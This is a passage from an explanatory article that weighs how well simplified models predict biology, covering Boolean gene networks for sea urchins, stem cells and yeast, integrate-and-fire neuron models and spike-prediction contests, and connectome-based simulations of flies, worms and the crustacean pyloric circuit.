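Istrail and Peter explain in *How Does the Regulatory Genome Work?* that the rules in the sea urchin model came largely from experiments that disabled one gene at a time. If disabling either A or B sharply reduces the activity of C, the rule is that C needs both. Matching those same experiments would therefore prove little. But it was far from certain that about 50 rules, each inferred for a single gene, would together produce the right pattern for 30 hours, because an error in one rule can spread to every gene downstream. The match is good evidence that the network is nearly complete, but weaker evidence that the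 model can predict new experiments. One untested prediction, described in The Node, is that removing Delta should also affect two genes called *genex* and *j(suh)*.

### Stem cells with one, two or three genes silenced

Xu, Ang and colleagues (2014), in *Construction and Validation of a Regulatory Network for Pluripotency and Self-Renewal*, made their predictions before doing the experiments. They studied mouse embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue of the body. Of the 30 genes in their network, 15 help keep the cell a stem cell and 15 are markers of early tissues. They took the connections between genes from published experiments, then inferred the logical rules from gene activity in 96 individual cells.

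Many sets of rules fitted those cells almost equally well, so Xu and colleagues simulated ten randomly chosen versions of the network, each from 100 starting states. In the simulations, they kept the genes *Esrrb*, *Oct4* and *Nanog* off one at a time, in pairs and all together. Then they silenced the same genes in living cells, using short pieces of RNA that block a gene's output, and measured all 30 genes.

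The predictions agreed with the measurements far better than random guesses would (p < 10⁻¹⁵), but anyone who knows which genes act on which can easily beat random guesses. Xu and colleagues also compared the simulation with predictions based only on the direct targets of each silenced gene, which is a more useful test. The simulation did better for *Esrrb* and for *Oct4*, where it showed more clearly the shift towards placental tissue that biologists had already observed. For *Jarid2*, both methods agreed with the experiment.

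The model was wrong about four genes in various conditions. For example, it predicted that silencing *Oct4*, *Nanog* and *Esrrb* would reduce the activity of *Tcf3*, but the activity rose. When Xu and colleagues inferred the rules again with the new measurements included, the model's predictions were corrected for two of the four genes, though only by fitting the data that had exposed the errors. The other two remained wrong. The tests were not fully independent of the model, because some of the published experiments used to build the network had silenced single genes. Silencing two or three genes at once was probably a harder test.

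### Why switches can be enough

On/off models can sometimes work even though the amount of a protein in a cell varies continuously, partly because many responses in cells are steep. Suppose the response to an amount x of some protein is xⁿ/(1 + xⁿ). If n is 1, x must increase 81-fold to raise the response from 10% to 90% of its maximum. If n is 4, a threefold increase is enough, so the response is much more like a switch. *A Stochastic Model of the Yeast Cell Cycle Reveals Roles for Feedback* attributes the steep responses in its model of budding yeast to enzymes that must modify a target protein in several places.

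Xu and colleagues found direct evidence of switch-like behaviour in stem cells. Many of the genes they measured had either high or low expression in each cell, and few cells fell in between. According to Davidson, a gene's product in the sea urchin switches on the next gene long before reaching its final level, so that level matters little.

A crude model without a clock can also work for yeast. Each event in the yeast cell cycle triggers the next, so a slow reaction delays later events without changing their order. Davidich and Bornholdt suggest that this is why the model works. But when Peter and colleagues changed the delay between genes in their sea urchin model from three hours to four, the model no longer matched the embryo. With the longer delay, the last gene in a chain of six would turn on five hours late, and signals between regions would probably arrive at the wrong stage.

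### What a switch leaves out

Most of the yeast failures involve amounts rather than presence or absence. Biologists often study an essential gene with a mutation that weakens its protein at high temperatures, but an on/off node cannot represent a weakened protein. Davidich and Bornholdt could not reproduce seven such mutants. In five of their 32 successes, they represented a weakened Wee1 by deleting it.

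The model has a similar problem with overproduction. Yeast cells with four times the normal amount of Rum1 divide normally, but those with eight times the normal amount get stuck in G2. The model gives both results if the modeller uses the "moderate" setting for the first and the "strong" setting for the second. But the model doesn't specify which amount each setting represents, so it could not have predicted where between four and eight times the normal amount the change would occur.

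Even Cdc2 (also called Cdk1) is more than an on/off switch. *Cdk1 activity acts as a quantitative platform for coordinating cell cycle progression*, a study of fission yeast, describes its activity as rising gradually, passing one threshold for copying DNA and a higher one for mitosis. Davidich and Bornholdt needed two nodes to approximate this. For some genes, a model must explain the amount of output. Istrail and Peter describe a stretch of DNA beside the sea urchin gene *endo16* that multiplies the effect of another stretch by four. The model of that gene combines on/off rules with continuous quantities.

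The yeast model also has no measure of time or cell size. Cells without Wee1 divide early but survive. Cells that lack both Wee1 and Rum1 divide so fast that they get smaller with each generation until they die, which the model does not predict.

Adding delays can fix part of this. Istrail and Peter give an example from the sea urchin in which a Delta signal turns on the gene *gcm*, *gcm* turns on *gatae*, and *gatae* turns on *six1/2*. Once *gcm* and *six1/2* are both active, they keep *gcm* on without the signal. If each step takes an hour, a four-hour signal leaves all three genes on permanently. A one-hour signal ends too early for *gcm* and *six1/2* to be active together, so all three genes turn off again.

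### Fifty billion trillion trillion wirings

If a model produces the right sequence, how likely is it that its wiring is right? Lau, Ganguli and Tang (2007), in *Function Constrains Network Architecture and Dynamics*, answered this for a model of budding yeast with 11 proteins. The model has 121 possible links, including those from a protein to itself. Each can be activating, inhibiting or absent, so there are 3¹²¹, or about 5.39 × 10⁵⁷, possible wirings.

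No computer could check every possible wiring one by one, but each protein's next state depends only on its own incoming links. Lau and colleagues therefore tested the 3¹¹ = 177,147 possible sets of incoming links for each protein separately, counted the sets that reproduced that protein's part of the 13-step sequence, and multiplied the counts together. They found that 5.11 × 10³⁴ wirings give the same full sequence. Only 10 links appear in all of them, while the published model has 34.

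Only about one wiring in 10²³ passes this test, so a network based on biochemical evidence would be very unlikely to pass by luck. But 5.11 × 10³⁴ wirings do pass, and no one could choose among them from the sequence alone.

The count also changes how to interpret the large basin of the resting state, G1. Among the wirings that produce the sequence, G1 is the largest attractor in 95.3%, and in those an average of about 75% of all states lead to it. Other paths can join a long sequence at many points, so the large basin is largely a consequence of the sequence. If the same holds for fission yeast, the model's 77% basin adds little to the evidence that the model is right, and comparing it with random networks exaggerates how unusual the basin is.

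Other features of the network do not follow from the sequence it produces. In the published budding yeast network, flipping one protein's state changes the states of 1.27 proteins on average at the next step. Only 3.1% of the equivalent networks with 34 links have a lower average. Lau and colleagues see this as a sign that natural selection has favoured resistance to such disturbances.

The stem-cell models are similarly uncertain. When Xu and colleagues inferred networks from four sets of single-cell data, 13 interactions appeared in all four networks and 41 in only one. Some of the differences may be real, since the cells and culture conditions varied. Even a correct rule doesn't always reveal the mechanism. In the inferred rules, the proteins Nanog and Sox2 often had to be present together, which suggested that they might bind to each other, but an experiment found no evidence of binding.

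### What drives the yeast cycle?

Many models of the yeast cell cycle treat the rise and fall in the activity of cyclin-dependent kinases (CDKs), the enzyme family that includes Cdc2, as the master oscillator. The Boolean models of both yeasts follow this view. They run through the cycle once after an outside signal and then stop in G1.

Sevim, Gong and Socolar (2010), in *Reliability of Transcriptional Cycles and the Yeast Cell-Cycle Oscillator*, modelled a rival explanation for the cell cycle in budding yeast. In their network, proteins that control genes switch one another on in a loop, so a pulse of activity can travel round it indefinitely. Such cycles can be artefacts of updating every gene simultaneously, as in Kauffman's networks, so Sevim and colleagues gave each link its own delay and added small random variations. They tried eight versions of the logic with randomly chosen delays,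 and from 0% to 35% of the networks kept up a regular cycle, depending on the version.

Both kinds of model can reproduce the normal order of events, so the way to tell them apart is to interfere with the CDKs. In *Checkpoints couple transcription network oscillator dynamics to cell-cycle progression*, Bristow, Leman and colleagues (2014) held CDK activity permanently high in budding yeast, which stops the cells from dividing. Of 856 genes whose activity normally rises and falls with the cell cycle, 206 kept cycling. About 40% of those 206 also kept cycling, with nearly the same period, in cells that lacked the cyclins that activate CDKs for DNA copying and mitosis. Something other than the rise and fall of CDK activity must be timing these genes. But about three quarters of the 856 stopped cycling, so CDKs also matter a great deal. When Bristow and colleagues instead triggered the cell's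 own responses to faulty DNA copying or chromosome separation, almost all of this cycling stopped.

Other evidence favours the CDKs. *Cyclin-Dependent Kinases and CTD Phosphatases in Cell Cycle Transcriptional Control*, a review, describes a single-cell study of budding yeast in which researchers switched individual cyclins on and off. The results did not fit a self-sustaining gene network. In the Cdk1 study, researchers held fission yeast cells in mitosis while lowering the enzyme's activity. They concluded that changes in that activity drive the periodic genes even when the cell does not enter the next phase.

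## How well does the integrate-and-fire model predict a single neuron?

A neuron either fires or does not, and the integrate-and-fire model describes the voltage that builds up before it fires. With a few additions, the model predicts most of the repeatable spikes of many real neurons to within a few milliseconds when an experimenter injects current directly into the cell body. In a living brain, most inputs arrive along a neuron's branches, and there is much less evidence that the model predicts spikes well under those conditions.

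### A capacitor with a leak

A neuron's membrane is a thin fatty layer that charge cannot easily cross, so charge collects on it as on a capacitor. Some charge leaks through channels, proteins that let particular ions (charged atoms) pass. The French physiologist Louis Lapicque described this arrangement in 1907, long before anyone had measured a channel.

Let V be the voltage across the membrane, E its resting value, C the capacitance and R the resistance of the leak. A current I that enters the cell either charges the capacitor, at the rate C dV/dt, or escapes through the leak, which carries (V − E)/R by Ohm's law. So

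I = C dV/dt + (V − E)/R.

Multiplying by R and writing τ for RC gives the usual form:

τ dV/dt = −(V − E) + RI.

When V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets V to E. The time constant τ determines how long an input affects V. At time τ after a brief pulse, 37% of the rise in V remains.

If a steady current starts when the neuron is at rest, the voltage climbs towards E + RI along the curve V − E = RI(1 − e^(−t/τ)). It reaches a threshold θ above rest after a time

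T = τ ln(RI/(RI − θ)).

Suppose τ is 20 ms, the current would eventually raise the voltage by 20 mV, and the threshold is 15 mV above rest. Then T is 20 ln(20/5), or about 28 ms, and the neuron fires 36 times a second. A current that would raise the voltage by 30 mV doubles the rate to 72, and one that would raise it by less than 15 mV never makes the neuron fire. Many versions include a refractory period, a short pause after each spike when the neuron cannot fire. A pause of 2 ms would reduce the rate in the first example from 36 spikes a second to 34.

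### The Hodgkin-Huxley model

In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a model of how a spike arises, based on measurements of a squid's giant axon. (An axon is the long fibre that carries spikes away from the cell body.) Ashwin, Coombes and Nicks (2016), in *Mathematical Frameworks for Oscillatory Network Dynamics in Neuroscience*, give its main equation, which can be written as

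C dV/dt = I − g₁n⁴(V − V₁) − g₂m³h(V − V₂) − g₃(V − V₃).

The last three terms are the potassium current, the sodium current and the leak. Each g is the largest conductance that its current can have, and each of V₁, V₂ and V₃ is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels are open. Each one moves towards a value that depends on the voltage, at a speed that also depends on the voltage. For n, the equation is

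dn/dt = (n∞(V) − n)/τₙ(V),

and m and h follow equations of the same form. Hodgkin and Huxley fitted all six of these functions to their measurements.

This model needs no threshold or reset. A rise in voltage opens sodium channels, sodium flows in, and the voltage rises further. The sodium channels then shut while potassium channels open, which brings the voltage back down.

The integrate-and-fire model leaves out the channels and the shape of the spike, so it cannot predict what happens if someone warms the neuron or blocks one type of channel with a drug (Gerstner and Naud, 2009, *How good are neuron models*). The Hodgkin-Huxley model can predict these effects, but in their simplest forms both models treat the neuron as a single point, without branches or an axon.

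The Hodgkin-Huxley model is also less literal than it looks. Brette (2015), in *What Is the Most Realistic Single-Compartment Model of Spike Initiation?*, notes that the sodium activation variable m is raised to the third power because 3 gave the best fit. Textbooks explain the exponent as three independent gates that must all be open, but real sodium channels do not work that way. Brette compares a paper plane, which flies, with a detailed wooden model that has more of an aeroplane's parts but cannot fly.

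### A moving threshold, adaptation and a sharp onset

Given a steady input, the basic model fires at regular intervals, while many real neurons slow down, which modellers call adaptation. A modeller can reproduce this by raising the threshold after every spike and letting it sink back. If the threshold in the example jumps by 3 mV at each spike and the increase decays with a time constant of 200 ms, the first spike still comes after 28 ms, but the next two intervals are about 41 and 60 ms. Adding a current that opposes the input after each spike has a similar effect.

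Another addition replaces the fixed threshold with a term that grows exponentially:

τ dV/dt = −(V − E) + Δ e^((V − θ)/Δ) + RI,

where V and θ are now measured on the same scale. Well below θ the new term is negligible. Above θ it raises the voltage, which makes the term larger still, so the voltage shoots up much as it does when sodium channels open. The smaller Δ is, the sharper the onset, and as Δ approaches zero the equation turns back into one with a fixed threshold. The adaptive exponential model combines this onset with a second equation for adaptation.

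### The spike-prediction competitions

From 2007 to 2009, neuroscientists ran competitions to find out which models best predict the spikes of real neurons. Experimenters injected the same fluctuating current several times into a neuron in a slice of rat brain. Contestants received the current for the whole recording but the neuron's response for only the first part. In 2009, they had 38 seconds of data to tune their models and had to predict the spikes in the next 22 seconds.

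Naud and Gerstner (2012), in *Can We Predict Every Spike?*, explain the score. It counts the model's spikes that fall within a few milliseconds of a real one and corrects for luck:

Γ = (c − r) / (½(n + m)(1 − r/n)).

Here n and m are the numbers of spikes from the neuron and the model, c is the number that coincide, and r is the number that would coincide if the model fired at random. Suppose both fire 100 times in 10 seconds and the window is 4 ms on either side. Then r is 8, and if 60 spikes coincide, Γ is 52/92, or about 0.57.

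We should not expect any model to score 1, because a neuron's response varies even when the current is the same. The organizers therefore computed the same score between pairs of the neuron's responses to one current and divided the model's score by the result. If the neuron scores 0.75 against itself, the model above gets 0.57/0.75, or about 75%. This method slightly inflates the scores of models that always produce the same response to a given current, since they add no variability of their own.

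| Year | Input | Window | Best score | Basic integrate-and-fire model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | fluctuating current | ±2 ms | 82% | not listed |
| 2008 | current that also depended on the neuron's voltage, as at real synapses | ±2 ms | 91% | 48% |
| 2009 | current from six simulated groups of neurons | ±4 ms | 76% | at most 38% |

The 2007 figure comes from an adaptive exponential model that ran as a benchmark outside the contest. The best contest entry scored 72%. *The quantitative single-neuron modeling competition* (Jolivet, Schürmann and colleagues, 2008) reports that every model with adaptation or a moving threshold did well, and that models with neither did much worse. The 2008 winner benefited somewhat from using different settings for each test recording. A similar model that used the same settings for every recording scored 84%.

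The 2009 winner was an integrate-and-fire model with a threshold that jumped at each spike and decayed on time scales of 10, 50 and 200 ms. Its makers fixed these time scales in advance, then searched for the three jump sizes that gave the best match. It had the fewest free parameters of any entry. Gerstner and Naud concluded from the contest that simple models with adaptation "can predict all the predictable spikes". This was roughly true for one type of fast-firing inhibitory neuron, where scores came close to 100%, but not for the pyramidal cell (the main excitatory cell type of the cortex), where the score was 76%, or 71.6% as Naud and Gerstner give it elsewhere.

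The contests were also about individual neurons. Gerstner and Naud stress that modellers had to tune the parameters to each cell, and that nobody should treat one set of parameters as "the" model of a pyramidal cell.

### 645 neurons from the mouse

A few recordings might be unrepresentative, but the Allen Institute for Brain Science has fitted the same family of models to 645 neurons from the visual cortex of mice. Teeter, Iyer and colleagues (2018) report the results in *Generalized leaky integrate-and-fire models classify multiple neuron types*. They tuned each model on one sequence of noisy current and tested it on another.

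The score is the share of the variance in spike timing that the model explains, at a resolution of 10 ms, divided by the share that one of the neuron's responses explains in another response to the same stimulus. If those shares are 56% and 80%, the model scores 70%. The median scores were as follows.

| Model | All neurons | Inhibitory | Excitatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 70.2% | 74.7% | 68.0% |
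| Basic, with a measured reset and a threshold that jumps after a spike | 67.7% | 73.6% | 65.2% |
| Basic, with currents after each spike | 72.4% | 80.7% | 67.5% |
| Both additions | 75.9% | 83.3% | 72.0% |
| Both, with a threshold that also follows the voltage | 77.6% | 84.1% | 74.8% |

For one class of inhibitory neurons, the basic model reached 93%. Comparisons between rows are rough because only about 250 of the neurons had received the stimulus needed to fit the second, fourth and fifth models. The scores may also be a little high, since Teeter and colleagues excluded neurons for which a model explained less than 20% of the variance in the tuning data.

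Three differences help explain why the basic model did so much better here than in the competitions. A resolution of 10 ms is less strict than one of 2 or 4 ms. Teeter and colleagues also adjusted the threshold of every model to the spikes of its own neuron, whereas the basic model in the 2008 contest was an off-the-shelf version. Finally, the input differed, and they warn that this makes scores from different studies hard to compare, because spikes are easier to predict when the current varies more. The 70% and the 38% therefore do not conflict, but neither is a general measure of how good the model is.

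### Why more detail did not help

The Allen Institute also had detailed models of some of its neurons, with realistic shapes and many channels. These explained a median of 65.1% of the variance if the branches were passive and 69.3% if the branches had active channels, slightly less than the basic integrate-and-fire model. The detailed models were at a disadvantage because the modellers had fitted them to other features of the recordings and not to spike times. In the 2009 competition, nobody submitted a detailed model before the deadline, but one that arrived late would have ranked third.

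Part of the difficulty is finding the right parameters. The simplest models in the competitions had about five, while the detailed ones had close to a hundred. Contestants with detailed models took many of these from published measurements of channels and adjusted only the rest. Even then, Teeter and colleagues note, repeated fits of a detailed model to the same data can produce very different parameter values. A simple model with a single best set of values is easier to tune well.

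The second row of the table shows a related problem. Teeter and colleagues measured how each neuron's voltage after a spike depended on its voltage before, and replaced the model's crude reset with that relation. The new model followed the voltage between spikes more closely but predicted the spikes less well. The same reset rule did help once the model also included the currents that follow each spike. In a real neuron the two effects act together, so correcting only one can remove an error that was offsetting another.

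The integrate-and-fire model may describe the onset of a spike more accurately than a single-point Hodgkin-Huxley model does. In the Hodgkin-Huxley model, sodium channels open gradually, with the open share going from 27% to 73% as the voltage rises by about 12 mV, so spikes should begin smoothly. Brette points out that spikes recorded at the cell body instead begin with a distinct kink. The exponential model describes how gradually a spike begins with the parameter Δ, which is about 1 mV in cortical neurons, while the properties of the channels predict about 6 mV. When researchers fitted Δ to spike times in one study, the best value was zero, which is equivalent to an ordinary threshold. Cortical neurons can also follow inputs that fluctuate several hundred times a second, about ten times faster than the single-point Hodgkin-Huxley model should allow.

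Brette attributes the sharp onset to the neuron's shape. Spikes start in the axon, 20 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre from the cell body. When sodium enters through channels there, most of the current flows into the much larger cell body, and the resistance along the way lets the voltage at the starting point rise above that in the cell body. The farther the channels are from the cell body, the more a given current raises the voltage around them. Beyond a critical distance, the first few channels to open raise it enough to open more, and nearly all of them open at once when the cell body passes a certain voltage. An electrode in the cell body therefore records something close to a fixed threshold.

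This is Brette's hypothesis. A rival hypothesis is that sodium channels help their neighbours to open, but nobody has found direct evidence of this in the part of the axon where spikes begin. If Brette is right, the fixed threshold is a good summary of how the channels behave together, even though it is false as a description of the channels themselves. A Hodgkin-Huxley model that includes the axon can produce the same behaviour, so Brette's criticism applies only to versions that treat the neuron as a single point and keep the channels' measured properties.

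### Inputs on the branches

In almost all of these tests, the experimenter injects current through an electrode in the cell body. A cortical neuron normally receives thousands of inputs along its dendrites, the branches that collect signals from other neurons. Injecting current directly into the cell body bypasses whatever the dendrites do to those inputs on the way.

Models that look equally good under injected current can differ when the input consists of spikes. Heiberg, Kriener and colleagues (2018), in *Firing-rate models for neurons with a broad repertoire of spiking behaviors*, compared two families of simple models that can both reproduce about twenty firing patterns seen in experiments with injected current. When the input was spikes, the two families behaved differently, and the many patterns within them were reduced to a few. This matters for whole-brain models built from such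 neurons, because the neurons in them receive spikes as input.

A few tests have gone beyond injecting current into the cell body. In one part of the 2009 competition, experimenters also injected current into a dendrite, 0.6 to 0.7 mm from the cell body, and a threshold model with two extra equations for the dendrite scored 83.8%. Another part used a neuron in a living brain, in a relay between the eye and the cortex, recorded while the animal's eye received visual stimulation. The contestants knew the spikes of the retinal cell that drove this neuron, and the winning threshold model predicted 90.5% of the neuron's spikes. Neither test is much like predicting a neuron that receives thousands of inputs spread across all its dendrites.

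Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, simulated a large pyramidal cell from a rat in detail, gave it random inputs all over its dendrites, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its spikes to the millisecond. These networks consist of layers of simple units, each of which adds up its inputs and passes on a result. The number of layers needed is a rough measure of how complicated the neuron is. A single unit was enough to predict an integrate-and-fire neuron, but the pyramidal cell required seven layers of 128 units each. The published version (2021) gives a range of five to eight layers.

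Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, which are channels at the synapses (the contacts between neurons). They pass more current when the voltage around them is already raised, so inputs that arrive close together on a branch strengthen one another. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the cell, one layer of 128 units was enough. They also studied a single branch with nine synapses, whose effect on the cell body depended on the order in which the synapses were active. Four units could reproduce this effect. In the basic integrate-and-fire model, synapses of equal strength are interchangeable.

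The result shows that a detailed model of a neuron is hard to imitate, which does not quite show that a real neuron is. Beniaguev and colleagues acknowledge that the number of layers is only an upper limit, because their training method might have missed a smaller network that does as well. The result also does not show how many spikes an integrate-and-fire model would get wrong with the same inputs. A simple sum of those inputs might still predict a neuron's spikes fairly well, even if imitating the neuron almost perfectly takes seven layers.

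Recordings from human tissue do suggest that some dendrites do more than add up their inputs. In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues reported spikes in the dendrites of human cortical neurons that were largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger them and shrank as the input grew stronger. In their simulations, this allowed one neuron to respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. A unit that adds its inputs and compares the sum with a positive threshold cannot do this, because if each input reaches the threshold alone, the two together must exceed it.

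## Do networks of simplified neurons predict what a nervous system does?

An integrate-and-fire neuron omits much of what a real neuron does with the inputs on its branches. That might not matter if a neuron's role depends mainly on which other neurons it connects to. In the fruit fly, a network of these simple neurons, connected according to a map of the real wiring, correctly predicted most of the neurons that drive feeding and grooming. But in the worm *C. elegans*, a simulation based on the wiring poorly predicted how strongly neurons respond to one another. Some of the worm's signals bypass the mapped connections, and in any animal the map leaves out quantities that can change what a circuit does.

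### 127,400 identical neurons

A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons in a nervous system. The connectome of the adult fly's central brain has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) turns it into a network of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each neuron rests at −52 mV, fires at −45 mV and then resets. When it fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of each neuron it contacts, depending on which neurotransmitter (chemical messenger) it probably releases. The size of the change is proportional to the number of synapses between the two neurons.

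Shiu and colleagues took nearly all the model's parameter values from earlier work. The one free parameter was the strength of a single synapse, which they set at 0.275 mV. The input from a synapse fades within about 5 ms, while the neuron's voltage takes about 20 ms to respond. A resting neuron therefore fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses are active at once or if weaker input keeps arriving.

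The model leaves out the shapes of neurons, direct electrical connections between them, internal states such as hunger, and neuropeptides, which are small protein-like molecules that can carry signals to distant cells. Its neurons fire only when something drives them. Shiu and colleagues did not expect the model to get firing rates right, so they mostly asked which neurons a stimulus activates and which of those neurons the behaviour requires.

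Many of the predictions concern MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) when the fly tastes sugar. To find neurons that can trigger feeding, Shiu and colleagues switched on candidates in the model one at a time and checked whether MN9 fired. To find neurons that feeding requires, they activated the sugar-sensing neurons and silenced candidates one at a time. They then tested the predictions in living flies, including flies engineered so that light could turn chosen neurons on or off.

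| Question | Prediction compared with real flies |
|---|---|
| Which of 106 cell types trigger extension of the proboscis? | 10 of the 11 predicted types did, and so did 4 of the other 95 |
| Which neurons does the response to water require? | right for 5 of 6 that the model called necessary, and for 4 of 5 that it called unnecessary |
| Which of five cell types does the response to sugar require? | the model found 3 of the 5 |
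| What do the taste neurons called Ir94e do? | they suppress feeding on weak sugar but not on strong sugar, as predicted |
| Which touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna excite the grooming neuron aBN1? | the group JO-CE does and the group JO-F does not, as predicted |

Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% were right. That figure makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because most of the 106 cell types in the first row have no effect on the proboscis. Guessing that none of them did would be right for 92 types, or 87%, compared with 101 for the model. Excluding the experiment in that row, 84% of the model's predictions were right.

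The last two rows are better evidence, since the answers were not obvious. Biologists had thought that Ir94e neurons attract flies to food. JO-CE and JO-F connect to aBN1 with similar numbers of synapses, 103 and 78, so judging by the direct connections alone, both should excite it. In the model, JO-F also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1, and when Shiu and colleagues silenced those three, JO-F did activate aBN1. They have not yet tried this in a fly.

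Most of the failures can be traced to particular idealizations. Switching on a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but has no such effect in the model. Phantom inhibits a neuron that inhibits another neuron that drives MN9, so it probably works by removing that second neuron's inhibition. In the model, no neuron fires at rest, so there is no inhibition to remove. The model also failed to predict the importance of a cell type called Usnea. Disabling a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides had the same effect as silencing Usnea, which suggests that it relies on signals the model omits.

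### Signals outside the worm's wiring

*C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published most of its wiring in 1986. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how neurons in the worm's head respond when one of them is activated. They used light to stimulate one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded calcium, which rises when a neuron is active, in the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, the second neuron's response passed a strict test of reliability.

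A signal from one neuron can reach another through several others, so Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network rather than simply comparing each response with the number of synapses between the pair. The simulation used connection strengths from the connectome, signs (excitatory or inhibitory) estimated from gene expression, and common assumptions about timing.

Pairs of neurons that the simulation predicted would respond strongly did tend to have larger responses. But across all pairs, the predicted sizes had an R² below zero, meaning they fit the measurements worse than guessing the average response for every pair would. Many neurons also showed no response to a neuron that connects to them directly. Randi and colleagues then let the strengths and signs of the mapped connections vary to fit the measurements. The agreement improved but was still poor, so bad estimates of strength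 and sign were probably not the only problem.

Neurons can also signal by releasing neuropeptides, which diffuse through the surrounding fluid to any cell with a matching receptor. To see how much this matters, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that stimulating it would not affect the neuron types URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. All three have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes.

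Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that responded reliably in normal worms but not in the mutants, so these pairs may communicate only in this way. The true number is probably higher, because the search misses pairs that also use synapses. Some of these signals took less than a second, so they do more than slowly adjust a neuron's sensitivity. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023) provides a draft map of such signals, based on which cells make each neuropeptide and which have receptors for it.

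Neuropeptides explain only part of the mismatch, since the mutants' responses fitted the wiring better than those of normal worms but still poorly. The simulation's assumptions about timing may be wrong, and a worm's responses vary with its state and history. The experiment could also have contributed, because Randi and colleagues held the worms still and had engineered them in ways that made them sluggish even when free. Still, when Randi and colleagues used their measurements to simulate spontaneous activity, the result matched recordings from other worms better than the simulation based on wiring did.

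### Why did the fly model do better?

The two studies asked different questions, so they do not show that wiring matters more in flies than in worms. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about a few output neurons, in circuits where biologists already knew which sensory neurons to stimulate. Randi and colleagues asked how large the response was in every pair of neurons they could measure. The worm simulation also had some success with the easier question of which pairs respond more strongly, and the fly model's success does not imply that it would predict response sizes well across the whole brain. Shiu and colleagues warn that their model will do badly on circuits with many neuropeptides or much inhibition at rest, and perhaps on precise timing.

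Size may also matter. Randi and colleagues point out that diffusing signals suit a tiny animal and might be slower, weaker or more local in a large brain.

The simplified networks have therefore been most useful for finding the neurons that carry a signal from a sense organ to a muscle. They have been much less reliable for predicting how strong a response will be or what the nervous system does without a stimulus. They also have difficulty with rhythms that a circuit generates by itself. *Quantitative prediction of intracellular dynamics and synaptic currents* (2025) argues that general-purpose integrate-and-fire models cannot capture the internal dynamics of the neurons in such circuits. Even with more realistic neurons, the wiring of a rhythmic circuit does not determine what the circuit does.

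### Twenty million versions of one circuit

In lobsters and crabs, a small group of neurons produces the pyloric rhythm, which moves stomach muscles. Three kinds of neuron, PD, LP and PY, repeatedly fire bursts of spikes in that order. All the chemical synapses between them are inhibitory, and LP and PY fire when they rebound from inhibition.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, simulated this circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses. They used five or six versions of each neuron, with different amounts of each ion channel, and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths. The combinations make 20,250,000 circuits. The neurons fired in the right order in about 4 million. Prinz and colleagues compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516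 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, every feature fell within the normal range.

These successful circuits had little else in common. They included every combination of the neuron versions, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak, as in the real animal. Even circuits whose rhythms differed by less than 10% in all 15 features could have very different synapses. Most of the strengths therefore can't be inferred from the rhythm, much as matching the yeast cell cycle left an enormous number of possible gene wirings. Knowing the wiring is not enough to predict the rhythm either, since nearly 98% of the circuits failed to produce a normal one.

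Do real animals vary as much as these models? Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of simulations can settle that. Real neurons do vary considerably. In 22 crabs, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, measured three potassium conductances in the same identified neuron and found that each differed three- to fourfold between animals. (A conductance measures how easily ions flow through a set of channels.)

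Synapse strengths may also matter less than the properties of the neurons themselves. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) tested 100 versions of the pyloric circuit that had different settings but similar rhythms. It found that changing the synapse strengths disrupted the rhythms less than changing the neurons' own channels did. This is a difficulty for anyone working from a connectome, which gives at least a rough guide to synapse strength but much less information about the channels in each neuron.

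### The average of 164 working neurons

When animals vary, a model built from the average of their measurements can behave unlike any of them. Golowasch and colleagues made 2,000 model neurons with random values for five conductances and picked out the 164 that fired exactly one spike per burst. When they built a neuron with the average conductances of those 164, it fired three spikes per burst.

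The reason lies in how two of the conductances work together. To fire a second spike, a neuron needs enough sodium conductance to start it and enough of one type of potassium conductance to recover from the first spike. A neuron therefore fires a single spike if either conductance is low. Here are three neurons from the study, the first two of which fire one spike per burst:

| Neuron | Sodium conductance (mS/cm²) | Potassium conductance (mS/cm²) | Spikes per burst |
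|---|---|---|---|
| Low potassium | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Low sodium | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Both moderate | 229 | 60 | more than 1 |

The first two neurons' conductances average 225 and 60, almost the same as the third neuron's. (The third neuron's other conductances differ too.) On a graph of sodium against potassium conductance, the one-spike neurons form an L, and the average of the points in an L can fall outside it. Of 500 neurons that Golowasch and colleagues drew at random from within about one standard deviation of the average, only 28% fired one spike per burst.

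Averaging did work for neurons that fire two or more spikes per burst. But to see the L, an experimenter has to measure sodium and potassium conductances in the same cell, because separate averages hide it even if every measurement is exact. The fly model gives every neuron the same typical properties, which could cause similar trouble wherever a circuit depends on particular combinations of them.

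### How far does a connectome narrow things down?

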